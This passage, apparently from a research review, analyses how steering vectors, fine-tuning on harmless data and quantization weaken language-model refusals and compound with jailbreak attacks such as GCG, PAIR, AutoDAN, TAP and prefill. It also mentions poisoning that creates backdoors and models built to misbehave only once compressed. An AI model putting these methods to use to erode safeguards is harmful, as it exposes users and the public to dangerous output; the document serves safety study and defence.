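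The simplest steering method raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful replies from 3% to 7% for direct requests and from 45% to 73% under attack. If steering and the attack acted independently, the combined rate would be 47%, and adding their separate increases to the 3% baseline (the rate without steering or an attack) would give 49%. Multiplying their effects on the odds of a harmful reply gives 67%, still below the observed 73%, but this estimate is sensitive to the baseline and would rise to 75% if the baseline were 2%. All five steering methods made a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model slightly safer against direct requests but raised the success rate of attacks by 10 to 16 percentage points.

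In Goyal and Daumé's explanation, a jailbreak prompt makes a harmful request look more like a harmless one inside the model. In a plot of activations from a Qwen model, harmful requests with a jailbreak prompt lay much closer to the harmless requests than harmful requests without one did. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer requests near the harmless group will also affect harmful requests that a jailbreak prompt has moved there.

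Steering for shorter answers can compound with some attacks and cancel another. Li and Kasneci tested such a vector on Qwen 7B:

| Attack | Original model | Steered model | Independence baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.6% | |
| Template that dictates the opening | 15.0% | 29.4% | 17% |
| Template that forbids refusal wording | 28.8% | 32.2% | 30% |
| Role-play template | 32.3% | 54.3% | 34% |
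| PAIR | 11.0% | 20.2% | 13% |
| AutoDAN, which searches for readable prompts | 44.4% | 70.5% | 46% |
| GCG, which appends computed characters | 37.9% | 17.0% | 39% |

GCG's success rate fell by more than half, while the rates for most of the other attacks rose sharply. If the increase on direct requests is real, this interaction exists on every scale. The characters GCG computes may stop working when the activations change, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the other five vectors tested on this model at the same strength all made GCG slightly more successful.

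A prompt attack can also weaken the effect of steering. Li and Kasneci steered Llama 3.1 toward accepting correction by humans, which raised the rate of harmful replies to direct requests by 16.1 percentage points. With the role-play template, the same vector raised the rate by only 1.5 points. Since no attack succeeded more than 4.7% of the time on the original model, steering and role-play together succeeded at most about 6% of the time. An attacker would have done better to ask directly or to use the template that forbids refusal wording, where steering raised the rate by 46.5 points.

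### Repairing the vector

One remedy is to include refusals of harmful requests in the examples used to build the compliance vector. Xiong and colleagues built a new vector from 50 ordinary instructions with helpful replies and 50 harmful requests with refusals. On Llama 3, replacing the earlier vector with this one reduced the rate of harmful replies from 36% to 5% for direct requests and from 93% to 76% under the CoP attack. These rates are close to the 4% and 73% measured without steering.

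It is less clear whether the new vector still reduced refusals of harmless requests. The model refused 2% of them without steering, 1% with the new vector and none with the old one. With only 100 requests, these differences are too small to show whether the new vector was successfully repaired or simply had no effect.

Goyal and Daumé also derived their steering vectors from examples that included refusals of harmful requests. The steered models usually still refused direct harmful requests, but every model became easier to jailbreak. Adding harmful requests to the examples may protect a model mainly against requests that look like those examples.

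Li and Kasneci took a different approach. Instead of removing the known refusal direction from the vector, they searched for the direction whose removal would do the most good. If *r* is a vector of length one, the repaired vector is:

v − (r · v)r

They then scaled the result back to its original length. To find *r*, they used 1,844 harmful requests, some of them inside templates, and minimized the loss of refusal words from the first few tokens of the replies. Two constraints kept the intended behavior strong and prevented extra refusals of harmless requests. These are the average success rates over direct requests and six attacks:

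| | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the refusal direction helped a lot on Qwen 14B but very little on the other two models. Removing the learned direction brought all three models close to or below their original rates. The improvement extended to PAIR, AutoDAN and GCG, attacks the researchers had not used in the search. On average, the repaired vectors kept at least 87% of the intended effect, and refusals of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests stayed within about 3 points of the original rate.

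In a test on Llama 3.1, dropping both constraints made attacks slightly less successful but raised refusals of those harmless requests by 50 points.

Each vector also seems to need its own repair, which took 90 minutes to two hours on a single high-end processor. The directions learned for different behaviors overlapped but were not identical. When Li and Kasneci removed the average of three learned directions from a sycophancy vector, the vector raised the success rate by 4.7 points instead of 10.6. Removing a direction learned for that vector alone brought the rate 5.5 points below the original model's.

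## Fine-tuning on ordinary data

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and its effect on refusals is harder to predict than that of a steering vector, which a developer can inspect before using. A dataset of customer questions or school mathematics normally contains no harmful requests and no refusals, so every reply answers directly. Training on these replies makes the model more likely to answer requests in general, which can make it less likely to refuse harmful ones.

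Fine-tuning on deliberately harmful data removes most refusals. Harmless data has a smaller and much less consistent effect, and there is little evidence on whether it makes prompt attacks in particular more likely to succeed.

### Harmful and harmless training data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, compared the two kinds of data on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They sent each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and had GPT-4 rate the replies from 1 to 5. These are the shares of replies that got the worst rating:

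| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8%, 91.8% | 0.3%, 80.0% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5%, 31.8% | 0.3%, 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5%, 23.9% | 0.6%, 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because the researchers used a different system prompt with each dataset. Ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 88.8%, a much larger increase than tens of thousands of harmless examples caused. This is unsurprising, since harmful examples train the model to do exactly what its safety training discouraged. The result for Alpaca and Dolly worried people more because developers routinely use such data with no intention of weakening the model's safety.

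The developer's training settings also affect the model's safety. On Llama 2, larger adjustments to the weights and smaller batches of examples generally led to more harmful replies, while extra passes through the data did not. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected.

Qi and colleagues used only direct requests to test the models they fine-tuned on harmless data. Their results show that this fine-tuning can raise the background rate of harmful replies, but do not show whether it raised the success rate of prompt attacks by more.

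### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning on ordinary data may weaken a model's refusals through catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses old behavior as it learns new material. Another possible explanation is that training for helpfulness upsets a balance between helping and refusing. In either case, it is useful to know whether the damage comes from the new material or from updating the weights.

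*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* describes training two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on equal numbers of examples from Alpaca and Dolly. As a control, the researchers had the Llama model answer the same questions and trained it on its own answers, using the same training method so that only the answers differed.

The model was much less harmful after training on its own answers than after training on the datasets' answers. With Dolly's questions, it was slightly safer than the original model after one pass through the data, but slightly less safe by the end of training. Updating the weights therefore seems to do little damage unless the answers are new to the model. The control can't separate the effect of new facts from that of a new style, because the datasets' answers differ from the model's own in both. The starting point is also uncertain,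 because the paper describes both models as instruction-tuned but links to the pretrained versions, which may have had little safety training to lose.

*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific explanation. Safety-trained models refuse some harmless requests, often because those requests are worded like harmful ones. Training on helpful answers to such requests teaches the model to answer where it would have refused, and it may then answer requests that really are harmful too.

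To test this, they made four versions of 100 harmless examples, changing the wording of the requests but keeping the answers identical. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests in the four versions. After training on each version, its average scores on 520 harmful requests were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 respectively, on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). With the original wording, the score was 1.00. They ran the training only once per version, but the scores rise in the order expected from the explanation.

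A model does not always generalize what it learns from fine-tuning. If a superficial feature distinguished the unusual requests, the model could learn a narrow exception and keep refusing most harmful requests.

Developers could easily cause this kind of damage by accident. A hospital or a security company might fine-tune a model because it refuses too many legitimate questions, the same problem Xiong and colleagues wanted their compliance vector to fix. The usual checks might not reveal the damage. A content filter flagged none of the examples in the larger dataset that Wang and colleagues built in this way, and the Llama model they trained on it refused 3.5% of ordinary instructions, compared with 3.0% before training.

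### How large is the effect on newer models?

Ordinary data did almost no damage in the same experiments. After training on 1,000 unaltered examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B averaged between 1.00 and 1.13 on AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests.

Other researchers have found more damage, sometimes in the same model. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), one pass of training on Dolly made three models substantially more harmful. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average harmfulness score afterward was 0.30 for Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.20 and 0.22 for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. *RefusalGuard* reports that training on school mathematics problems substantially reduced the safety of Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller Gemma-2-2B, though less than training on harmful data did.

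All three studies include Llama-3.1-8B, so the difference in their results must come from the data, the training or the measurements. The Dolly experiment used a much larger dataset than Wang and colleagues did, which may explain part of the difference.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering, including fine-tuning on harmless data, and tried 40 combinations of training settings for each. To show the worst case, it reported the most harmful result in which the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average harmfulness score was 0.35 after harmless training and 0.85 after deliberate tampering. A developer who picks sensible settings and isn't trying to cause harm would probably get a score below 0.35, but couldn't confirm that without testing the model for safety.

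These are small models by the standards of late 2026. The largest that Hossain and colleagues tested had 70 billion parameters, and they tested it only with harmful data. However, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* found that a commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, became less harmful after fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly. The researchers suspect that OpenAI applies safeguards during or after the training, so the result is better evidence about OpenAI's service than about fine-tuning itself.

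Results for specialized models are also mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Seven of the medical models violated safety rules less often than their counterparts. On average, the medical models' violation rate was 3.4 points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. Results varied by model family. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than the originals, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. The 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma was less safe than its counterpart, and the 27-billion-parameter version was safer.

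*JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests models in multi-turn Japanese conversations, found that medical fine-tuning reduced safety in both of its closest comparisons. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for Qwen3-8B and from 6.40 to 4.85 for Qwen3-32B. Both medical models belong to one series, so they may share whatever caused the drop. A hospital can't infer much about a particular model from the average effect of medical training, so it would have to test the one it plans to use.

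### Measuring a fine-tuned model

*Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that searching for standard refusal phrases undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models, because these models may word their refusals differently. The undercount would make ordinary fine-tuning look more dangerous than it is.

Phrase matching can also count harmless replies as failures. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) compared a search for refusal phrases with a safety classifier on 91,090 replies to harmful requests. The two disagreed on 9,653 replies, and in 92% of those cases the reply contained no refusal phrase but the classifier rated it safe. After one training run on Wang and colleagues' most damaging dataset, 94% of replies to harmful requests had no refusal phrase, but the average harm score was only 2.47 out of 5.

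Random variation in training is another source of error. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, the researchers repeated each training run with five random seeds, which affect details such as the order of the examples. They tested the models on the 440 requests in SorryBench after every pass through the data, 150 saved models in all. Harmfulness rose in every combination of open model and original dataset, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. After four passes through Dolly, for example, the Llama model complied with between 73% and 82% of requests. Someone who trained one model on each of two datasets could easily mistake a gap of that size for a difference between the datasets.

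### Do prompt attacks gain more than direct requests?

Most of these experiments used only direct requests, so they can't show whether fine-tuning interacts with prompt attacks. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) tested a model before and after fine-tuning, both with and without prompt attacks. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B separately on six datasets: Alpaca, three small specialist collections, and two collections of harmful requests with harmful answers. They then sent direct requests from HarmBench and ran three automated attacks, GCG, AutoPrompt and PEZ, with five attempts each.

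| Training data | Direct requests | Average of three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 17.0% | 18.8% |
| Alpaca | 17.5% | 20.4% |
| Electrical engineering | 17.0% | 20.0% |
| Legal | 17.5% | 21.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 17.75% | 21.7% |
| Harmful, first collection | 57.0% | 42.5% |
| Harmful, second collection | 62.25% | 61.7% |

Fine-tuning on each of the four harmless datasets raised the success rate of attacks slightly more than that of direct requests. For Alpaca, the average success rate rose by 1.6 points under attack and 0.5 points for direct requests. All three formulas (adding the gains, assuming independence and multiplying the odds) predict a joint rate of about 19%, slightly below the observed 20.4%.

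The difference is too small to mean much. Each attack used 80 requests, so the rise of 1.6 points amounts to four more successes in 240 tests. Legal and cybersecurity training added seven. Kaya's 8-bit copies showed that verdicts change on some requests even when a model has barely changed. A few more changes in one direction than the other would produce a rise of this size. Pandey and colleagues suggest that specialist training makes models more vulnerable in particular areas, but under GCG the cybersecurity model's higher rate on cybercrime requests reflects one extra success in 16.

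The attacks were also weak. On the original model, they succeeded only slightly more often than direct requests, and GCG did worse, at 13.8%. If a prompt attack hardly reduces the safety margin, there is little for fine-tuning to combine with. Testing whether the two compound requires a stronger attack, preferably one that a black-box attacker could run, since all three of these use the model's internals. The direct requests also came from a list of 400 rather than the 80 used for the attacks, so the choice of requests could explain part of any gap.

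Pandey and colleagues stopped each training run when the model's prediction error reached a fixed level. This made the runs easier to compare but may have kept the changes small. Under PEZ alone, training on Alpaca also raised the success rate only slightly for two other models, from 23.0% to 24.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 21.3% to 22.0% for Falcon-7B.

Training on the harmful datasets reversed the pattern, raising compliance with direct requests more than compliance with requests under attack. After training on the first harmful collection, the model complied with 57.0% of direct requests and 42.5% of requests under attack. Once a model is willing to answer, the text that these attacks add may only make the request harder to understand. Training can also be designed to produce the opposite result. Research from 2025, which Hossain and colleagues build on, found that training can make a model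 susceptible to known types of jailbreak.

The researchers also looked for features of the training data that predict vulnerability. Attack success tended to rise with the toxicity of the training text and the length of the replies (correlations of about 0.7). However, there were only six datasets, and the two harmful ones had the most toxic text and by far the highest success rates. The correlations may therefore mostly reflect the difference between those two datasets and the other four.

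### Attacks on published fine-tunes

*Fine-Tuning, Quantization, and LLMs* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, found much larger differences with a stronger attack. It tested the black-box attack TAP on models that other people had fine-tuned and published, using 50 harmful requests and repeating each test three times. TAP succeeded on 64% of requests against Llama-3.1-8B and on 100% against two models derived from it. For Llama-3-8B, the rate was 62% for the original, 100% for three derivatives and 68% for a fourth, which writes database queries.

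These figures give each version's success rate under attack but not how often it answered direct requests. A derivative that scored 100% might have answered every request without an attack, so the comparison can't show that fine-tuning and the attack compounded. Some of the original models also left little or no room for an increase, because the attack already succeeded on 100% of requests against Qwen2 and Mistral and on 98% against MPT-7B.

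Some of the derivatives are also not examples of ordinary fine-tuning. Three belong to the Dolphin series, whose maker deliberately filters refusals out of the training data. Code Llama comes from a version of Llama 2 without the chat model's safety training, so its higher rate is not evidence that fine-tuning removed any safeguards. The model for database queries is a better example of a harmless specialist fine-tune, and its rate rose by 6 percentage points, or three requests out of 50. The collection of public fine-tunes in *Safety Direction Adapter* is similarly mixed and includes models trained on harmful data and models with their refusals removed. An average over either collection would exaggerate the risk from ordinary training.

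Kumar and colleagues repeated the attacks with guard models screening both the prompts and the replies. The success rate fell to 0% for all 26 models, including the fine-tuned ones and compressed copies of three Llama models. The guard stopped about 67% of the harmful prompts before they reached the model and caught the rest in the replies. If a guard does stop every attack, it hardly matters how much fine-tuning has weakened the model.

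This test is not enough to support that conclusion. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which makes the guard models. Zero successes on 50 requests is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, and an attacker can make many more attempts. The paper also doesn't report how often the guard blocked harmless requests, so its perfect score could be partly due to blocking too much.

### Keeping refusals intact

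The simplest safeguard is to add harmful requests with refusals to the fine-tuning data. In the 2023 experiments, adding 250 such examples to Alpaca reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of the most harmful replies from 31.8% to 21.8%. Adding more did not help much. The rate was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000, still well above the 5.5% before fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues suggest that a small set of example refusals can't replace the original safety training, which also used human preferences between replies.

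Screening the data for harmful content takes little effort but would miss the harmless-looking examples that Wang and colleagues used. Checking each dataset separately can also miss harm that arises only when datasets are combined. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned data with little effect alone created a backdoor, a hidden behavior activated by a trigger in the prompt, once they added clean, contrasting data.

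Other methods change the training itself. *RefusalGuard*, which preserves the geometry of refusal in the model's activations, kept refusals much more intact than standard fine-tuning did when the training data was harmless mathematics. But it also reduced performance, most clearly in a test on Qwen2.5-7B with harmful training data. The model scored 63.5% on mathematics problems with RefusalGuard, compared with 72.5% after standard fine-tuning. On a dataset of general instructions, it scored 74.0%, compared with 80.2%. The paper calls RefusalGuard's mathematics results after harmless training competitive, but a developer fine-tuning a model to improve its mathematics might not accept the nine-point loss seen with harmful data.

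The original developer can instead try to make refusals durable before releasing the model. This is the only one of these options that the developer of an open model controls. The results in *TamperBench* are mostly discouraging:

- CRL, which trains the model's internal representations to resist harmful use, lowered the average harmfulness score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It had almost no effect on general knowledge, but it also gave almost no protection against deliberate tampering.
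- TAR, which simulates tampering during training, lowered the worst score by 0.12. The model's score on the knowledge test fell from about 45% to 18%, partly because it stopped giving answers in the required format.
- CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the knowledge scores of two Llama models from between 38% and 46% to between 7% and 9%. Guessing would give about 10% on this test. Even so, the average harmfulness score after malicious tampering was still at least 0.70.

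Deliberate tampering tests a defense much harder than ordinary fine-tuning does, because in ordinary fine-tuning nobody is searching for the settings that do the most damage. A method like CRL could be worth using against accidental damage even though it fails against an attacker who has the model's weights.

Removing the weights that a model relies on to produce harmful replies may offer stronger protection. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* tested this by pruning models before training them on Dolly. Pruning lowered the harmfulness score after training by 88% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.300 to 0.036. The reduction was 59% for Qwen2.5-14B and 32% for Qwen2.5-32B, so the method may be less useful for large models.

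A developer who has already fine-tuned a model can try to repair it. *Safety Direction Adapter* describes a patch that needs no further training, and *SafeTune* (2026) is a software library for measuring and restoring lost safety. SafeTune's advice on which repair to use is based entirely on models its makers weakened themselves, so a developer would still need to test whether the recommended repair works on a model weakened by ordinary data.

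## Quantization

Quantization rounds a model's weights, whereas fine-tuning moves them toward whatever the training data rewards. Measurements of quantization's effect on refusals range from no change to near-total collapse, even though nobody chooses the direction of the rounding errors. Some compressed models refuse more than the originals.

### Rounding to 8 or 4 bits

Software usually quantizes weights in small groups. For each group it finds the lowest weight, *z*, and a step size, *s*, and moves every weight *x* to the nearest step:

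rounded x = z + s × round((x − z) / s)

Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.30 to 0.45. Four bits can represent sixteen values, with fifteen steps between the lowest and the highest, so the step *s* is 0.75 / 15 = 0.05. A weight of 0.12 lies 8.4 steps above the lowest value. This rounds to 8, so the weight becomes 0.10, an error of 0.02. Eight bits can represent 256 values, which makes the step about 0.003, and the same weight becomes 0.1206, an error of 0.0006.

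One extreme weight can reduce the precision of every weight in its group. If the highest weight were 2.70, the 4-bit step would be 0.20, and weights of 0.12 and 0.18 would both become 0.10. Smaller groups limit this problem, but every group needs its own *s* and *z*, so a 4-bit copy with groups of 64 takes up about 4.5 bits per weight.

Common options for quantizing a model include GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. Its variants have names such as Q8_0, Q4_K_M and Q2_K, where the digit is the approximate number of bits per weight. AWQ runs the model on sample text to find the weights that most affect its output, then rescales them to reduce the damage from rounding. GPTQ rounds the weights in stages, adjusting the remaining ones to compensate. A host can also compress the key-value cache, which stores intermediate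 results while the model runs, instead of the weights. All of these methods try to preserve the model's general output, but none specifically protects refusals.

### Refusals can collapse while quality scores hold

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 compressed copies of six small models with the originals to test whether a developer could skip safety tests if a copy still scored well on quality. Quality was measured mainly by how closely a copy's answers matched reference texts. In nine copies, quality improved or fell by less than 2 points while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. A tenth copy just missed the quality cutoff, and its refusals fell by 11 points.

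| Format | Copies tested | Stable quality, refusals down at least 10 points | Largest change in refusals, according to a judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

Q4_K_M, AWQ and GPTQ all store weights at roughly 4 bits, so bit width can't explain the difference between them. Mistakes by the judge model probably can't explain it either, because when a second judge model relabeled 11,470 replies, it agreed with the first on 89.9%, and all ten of the worrying copies stayed in the same category.

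The quality scores are less convincing. The two copies that lost the most refusals, both of Llama-3.2-1B, gained more than 8 points on the main quality measure. Rounding shouldn't improve a model, so their answers probably changed in some way that happens to score higher on that measure. Kadadekar also ran the GGUF copies in different software from the AWQ and GPTQ copies. Differences between the programs, such as how they format a conversation, could account for part of the gap.

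### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya tested fewer models but checked each change more thoroughly. He made 4-bit copies of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and compared each with its original in two tests, with random sampling turned off.

In the first test, Kaya sent 562 harmful requests and prefilled each reply with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, taken from a version of the model without refusals. Refusals are weakest under prefill, so any damage should be easiest to find there. The original Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content 18.0% of the time, and the 4-bit copy 24.2%. The increase was larger under human labels, at 19.4 points (95% interval 6 to 33). Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B showed no significant change.

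In the second test, Kaya sent 400 jailbreak prompts and let each model begin its own reply. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of them at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits, a drop of 10.3 points. This time, neither Qwen model's compliance rate changed significantly.

The compressed Llama model also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2% compared with 9.5% for the original, while its refusals of ordinary safe requests hardly changed. It had therefore not become better at recognizing harm. Kaya had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

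Kaya used 8-bit copies as a comparison to see whether changes like these could be noise. The original Qwen2.5-3B and Llama models gave identical replies when he reran them on 100 requests, so the hardware added no variation. The 8-bit copies assigned almost exactly the same probabilities to a set of reference texts as the originals did, but only 7% to 35% of their prefilled replies matched the originals' word for word. A tiny difference can change one early token and then the rest of the reply, which is why so many individual verdicts changed. However, the 8-bit copies' overall rates of harmful replies moved by no more than 1.2 points, while the two 4-bit shifts were much larger and mostly in one direction.

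### The size of the error or its pattern

A 4-bit copy is the original model plus a particular set of small errors. If refusals are fragile, any errors of that size might push a model the same way, and the direction would be a property of the model. Alternatively, the direction might depend on exactly which weights moved up and which moved down. Kaya separated these explanations in five steps, using Qwen2.5-3B under prefill and Llama-3.2-3B under jailbreak prompts:

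1. He subtracted the original weights from the rounded ones to get the rounding error, *E*.
2. He added *E* back to the original weights without compressing them. This reproduced both shifts, so they came from the changed weights and not from the software that runs compressed models.
3. He subtracted *E* instead of adding it. Every weight moved just as far as before, but in the opposite direction.
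4. He made the six random versions described earlier, three by shuffling the errors within each group and three by replacing them with random noise of the same size.
5. He added half of *E* and twice *E*.

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, prefill | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding error reversed | −3.0 points | +3.7 points |
| Random errors of the same size, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |
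| Half the rounding error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Actual 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Twice the rounding error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

Reversing the error reversed the estimated shift, and random errors of the same size had almost no effect on average, so the shift depends on more than the size of the error. Neither reversed result is significant alone, but both differ clearly from the result for the actual copy.

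The evidence for Llama is less clear. The three shuffled versions reduced compliance by nearly 5 points on average, about half the shift from the real rounding error, so Llama may generally tend to refuse more when its weights change. Six random versions are also too few to show how unusual the real error is. Its effect on Llama is about 1.8 standard deviations from their average. The 4-bit copy may therefore be just one draw from a wide range of possible perturbations, some of which make a model more compliant and some less.

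Other compression methods produce different errors and results. AWQ reproduced most of Qwen2.5-3B's shift (+4.8 points) but not Llama's (+1.0), and Q4_K_M did not significantly shift either model. MXFP4, another 4-bit format, had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-3B but lowered Llama's compliance by 16.0 points.

Kadadekar and Kaya both found that Q4_K_M usually changes little, but their results for AWQ and GPTQ differ. In Kadadekar's tests, the refusal rates of AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-3B fell by 23 and 21 points. Kaya's AWQ copy of the same model hardly changed, and his GPTQ copy complied with jailbreak prompts 5.2 points less often. They used different software and different requests, so readers can tell little about a copy's safety from the label "AWQ" or "GPTQ".

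### Uneven changes and broken models

Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, found that compression can affect related safety tests differently. They sent 300 requests from each of two benchmarks to versions of Qwen3-4B:

| Version | Complied with harmful requests | Complied with requests to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.7% | 42.7% |
| 8-bit | 13.3% | 47.0% |
| AWQ | 11.0% | 45.3% |
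| 4-bit, simple rounding | 19.0% | 53.7% |

Only the 11-point rise in deception at 4 bits is clearly larger than the margin of error for samples of this size. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B's compliance with harmful requests rose from 56.7% to 77.6% at 4 bits, but many of the extra "compliant" replies may have been nonsense that contained no refusal. The share of replies stuck in repetition rose from 3% to 42%, and the model's score on a programming test fell from 41% to 9%.

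*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) reports a more extreme case. SmoothQuant, which rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits, broke Gemma-7B so completely that its replies were invalid or irrelevant, yet the classifiers gave it an attack success rate of 100%. In most of the other English tests, compression changed the success rate by less than 3 percentage points, in either direction. Safety sometimes fell much more in other languages. In Arabic, Llama-3.1-8B gave safe replies to 32% of harmful requests before GPTQ quantization and 15% after.

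Some of the most alarming figures for quantization come from methods that also retrain the model. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three such methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which originally complied with 0.3% of harmful requests. After retraining on harmless data, the 8-bit copies complied with 15% to 42%, and going down to 4 bits added less than 2 percentage points. Rounding to 8 bits changes a model's weights very little, so the retraining probably caused most of the increase. Precision mattered much more below 4 bits. With QLoRA, the worst of the three methods, compliance rose from 42% at 4 bits to 82% at 2 bits.

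### Compressing the key-value cache

A model uses all the earlier tokens to produce each new one. It keeps two lists of numbers for each earlier token, called a key and a value, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This cache takes a lot of memory in long conversations, so hosts often store it at lower precision. A safety test of the weights alone would miss any damage this causes, and an outside user couldn't tell that the host had done it.

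*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* measured how many of the original model's refusals turned into compliance when the cache was compressed. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals and Mistral-7B lost 15.2%, but Llama-3.1-8B lost only 0.8%. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits.

The usual quality check, perplexity, would have caught the problem in Qwen but not in Mistral. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a sample of text. Qwen's was about 1,800 times higher at 6 bits, so the whole model had broken down, while Mistral's rose by only 3% at 4 bits. At very low precision, models can become more likely both to comply with unsafe requests and to refuse safe ones. With a 2-bit cache, Yi-1.5-9B complied with 55% of the unsafe requests it had previously refused, and it refused 85% of safe requests, up from 2%.

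Bit width predicted the loss of refusals no better than perplexity did. In a simulation with evenly spaced 8-bit values, Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.2% of its refusals. In vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, it lost 30.3% with one standard 8-bit format and 7.1% with another. Both vLLM formats use some of their bits to cover a wider range of numbers, which leaves fewer for precision.

The study traces much of the damage to extreme values. If a few channels in the cache have very large ranges, the step size becomes too coarse for the smaller signals that refusals may depend on. Giving each group of 64 channels its own scale reduced Gemma's losses at 2 bits from 91.8% to 2.7%. The same fix hardly helped Qwen, where the damage was concentrated in the first layer. Keeping the cache for the first two layers at full precision cut Qwen's losses from 90.3% to 1.9% and used only 7% more cache memory.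 A host needs about 35 minutes on one processor to find out which fix a model needs.

### Is quantization a precondition for jailbreaks?

Quantization is sometimes a precondition in the attack-graph sense, but it lowered the success rate of jailbreak prompts on Kaya's Llama model from 0.450 to 0.348. For the quantized model, the earlier formula for the probability of the additional route that a perturbation opens would give (0.348 − 0.450) / (1 − 0.450), or about −0.19, which is impossible because a probability can't be negative.

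Other work is just as mixed. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression can weaken refusals or unintentionally strengthen them, and, according to Al Hakim and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues found that moderate compression may improve resistance to jailbreaks. A node in an attack graph therefore has to specify a particular quantized copy and its cache settings, because neither the number of bits nor a quality score reliably predicts whether the model will refuse more or less often. For example, half of Llama's rounding error barely changed the probabilities the model assigned to normal text but lowered its compliance by 5.8 points.

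This variation can help an attacker even if compression has no effect on average. An attacker who can choose between several hosts of the same model needs only one whose copy is more compliant. A malicious supplier can also build a model that behaves normally at full precision and misbehaves only after someone compresses it.

Whether compression and a prompt attack compound is a separate question, and Agnihotri and colleagues provide the four rates needed to answer it for one attack. They searched for text that, when added to a request, would make the 4-bit Qwen3-4B comply while the original still refused. They then tested it on 426 new requests:

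| | Direct requests | With the added text |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.9% | 32.6% |
| 4-bit copy | 44.1% | 46.2% |

With the attack text, the gap between the original model and the compressed copy widened from 8.2 to 13.6 points. The compressed copy's rate under attack was about 5 points above all three baselines (adding the gains, assuming independence and multiplying the odds). Because the text lowered the original model's rate and raised the compressed copy's, changing the scale would not remove the interaction. But if the four samples were independent, the margin of error would be about 9 points, so the interaction could be due to chance. Most of the widening came from the original model refusing more. A search for refusal phrases gave a much higher rate of 80% for the compressed copy under attack, mainly because many of its replies only sounded compliant.

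### Why an unchanged refusal direction can be misleading

Compression barely changes the refusal direction, which suggests that it doesn't destroy the mechanism behind refusals. Kadadekar extracted the direction from each original model and from its AWQ and GPTQ copies. The cosine similarity between the original and compressed directions was above 0.97 in every case, even for copies that had lost more than half of their refusals.

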